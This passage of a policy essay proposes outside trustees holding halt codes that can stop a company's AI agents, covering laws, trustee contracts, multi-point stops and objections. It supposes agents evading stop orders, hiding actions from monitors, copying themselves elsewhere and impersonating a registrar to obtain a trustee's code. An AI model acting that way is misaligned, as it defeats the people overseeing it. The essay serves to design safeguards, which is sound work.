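Power over a company and a working halt code can support each other. The code can stop an agent in the hours before the directors meet, and a trust that elects the directors can replace a chief executive who keeps dismantling the halt server. A board could order management to set up halt codes and require its own approval for any change to the registrar's contract.

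| Arrangement | Status | Who decides on a stop | Outside holders of halt codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or later | People the deployer assigns | Probably allowed, not required |
| Korea's emergency shutdown | In force | The head of any central agency | Ignored |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force | The developer or provider, or an agency | Ignored |
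| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee on 26 November 2026 | The secretary of homeland security | Ignored |
| California panel's plan | Recommendation | State officials, if the company refuses to act | Ignored |
| Anthropic's trust | Operating | Management, under directors whom the trust partly elects | No known codes |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Operating | The committee for releases, staff for running systems | No known codes |

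### Appointing a trustee

An operator that chooses its own trustees can choose people who will never oppose it. California's panel saw the same problem with AI auditors. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The panel suggested that officials could assign auditors instead. The registrar could likewise keep a list of qualified people and select five trustees from it, and the operator could object to one for a stated reason. California's new register of AI auditors might be a good place to find candidates.

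A trustee shouldn't own shares in the operator, work for it or sell it other services. Nor should a trustee work for a competitor, because people who do would profit from a false halt. If the operator is a listed company, the contract should also forbid trustees to trade its shares, since a trustee who is about to stop the main product knows something that other investors don't. A non-renewable term of perhaps four years would remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment.

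Finding trustees with enough information is harder. Perez observes that the developer usually knows most about a model and has the strongest interest in keeping it running. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic has committed to this, and OpenAI has promised to match it. These evaluators would be well-informed trustees, but the arrangement depends on contracts. A company that ended the contract might take away both the trustee's access to information and the halt code.

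A smaller operator can send its trustees the most serious alarms and give them a contact at the company that monitors its gateway. Trustees will have to keep trade secrets, but the confidentiality clause should let them speak to the registrar, the police and regulators. California protects some safety employees at large AI developers who report serious dangers, and its panel wants to extend this protection to contractors and former employees. An outside trustee might then count as a contractor, but until the law changes, the contract has to provide the protection.

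The contract should list events that justify a halt. Existing laws and bills supply some useful wording:

- People face imminent danger to life or health.
- An agent is resisting or evading an instruction to stop.
- An agent is hiding its actions from the people monitoring it.
- An agent is inside another organisation's systems without permission.
- The agents are causing other serious harm, and nobody at the operator is answering.

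The rule for using a halt code should require only a reasonable belief that there are grounds for a shutdown, because a trustee can't wait for proof. It should also exclude some grounds, such as a dispute over fees or dislike of the company's next product.

The operator should indemnify A for a false halt made in good faith, covering A's legal costs and any damages. If the halt bankrupts the operator, A may have to pay these, so the operator should also buy insurance that pays A directly. An indemnity doesn't stop customers from suing A, so the operator's terms of service should allow emergency halts and protect the people who order them. A court may not enforce such a clause against someone who wasn't a customer.

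A could also face a claim for not halting. Most people have no legal duty to rescue strangers, but someone who has accepted a safety role may have one. Many people would refuse the job on those terms. The contract could therefore give A the power to halt without a duty to use it, and limit A's duties to keeping the code safe, attending drills and answering the phone. If the indemnity covers only one choice, A's lawyer will recommend that choice, so it should cover honest decisions both to halt and to wait.

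The rules for revoking codes already partly cover the removal of trustees, because an operator that could dismiss a trustee at will wouldn't need to revoke the trustee's code. The trustee's contract should therefore end early only if the trustee resigns, acquires a conflict of interest, breaks a listed rule or becomes unable to act. The registrar and two other trustees could decide whether one of these has happened.

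### Several places to stop

Perez's main proposal is to require a working stop in several places, and he lists six: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control these parts. An agent cut off from one tool may just try another.

He would require each firm to maintain a way to stop the system at the point the firm controls, and to use it when ordered. In an emergency, an agency could also order cloud companies, gateways and model hosts to interrupt specified activity. The firms would have to agree on a plan before deployment. Without a legal duty, cooperation depends on goodwill. Antivirus companies and domain registries worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm after it appeared in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't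 force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

An operator can get part of this by contract. The cloud company and the model provider could each agree to suspend the operator's account when they receive a signed order from the halt server. The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers about technical help with compliance, and those agreements could include a clause on emergency stops.

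Perez warns that giving more people the power to stop a system creates more opportunities to impersonate one of them. Each firm therefore has to verify that an order is genuine and that its sender has the authority to demand that particular action. The cloud company should accept orders only from the halt server, not from five callers who claim to be trustees.

Impersonators could also target the trustees. A capable agent might imitate the registrar's voice and ask A to read out the code for a "test", or tell A that the emergency is over. Trustees should never give their code to anyone who calls them, and should call back on a number they already have.

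Some harm will happen before any stop takes effect. Perez suggests delaying actions that are hard to undo, for example by holding a payment before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the operator holds every large payment for two hours, A has two hours to fetch an envelope before the money is gone.

### Objections to kill switches

Critics first object that, as Axios points out, no red button exists for AI as a whole. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. This is a strong objection to one switch for all AI, but a weaker one to a halt code for a single company's service, because the company knows which machines it rents and can close its own gateway. The code would still fail against an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.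 Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle, but his database contains hardly any cases of AI resisting a stop, so his findings can't show what would happen with more capable systems.

A stop can also hurt people who depend on the service. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill raises continuity concerns for businesses. The bill addresses these in part, since the secretary must consider backup systems, earlier versions of the software and the risk to critical infrastructure. Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the AI system, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. An organisation that can't do this is at risk even if nobody ever uses a halt code, because its AI supplier may have an ordinary outage.

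The risk of abuse is harder to address. A government that can order a shutdown may use the power against a company it dislikes, and a private holder may use it for extortion. Official abuse would be easier to challenge if shutdown orders required public reasons, quick review and a time limit, but the company would still lose customers while it waited. Trustees have less to gain from abuse because their codes work only once and other people can restart the service. A company might reasonably prefer five such trustees to one powerful official, but having trustees wouldn't prevent the official from ordering a shutdown under a law like Lieu's.

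Supporters of the bill answer the complaint about innovation with a comparison to cars. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, in the sponsors' announcement. He argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and enter "higher-stakes markets". He may be right, but a company that trusts its halt codes too much might give its agents access to a power grid that it would otherwise have denied them, and the codes could then make a disaster more likely. The operator should therefore decide what its agents may do on the assumption that the halt will sometimes fail.
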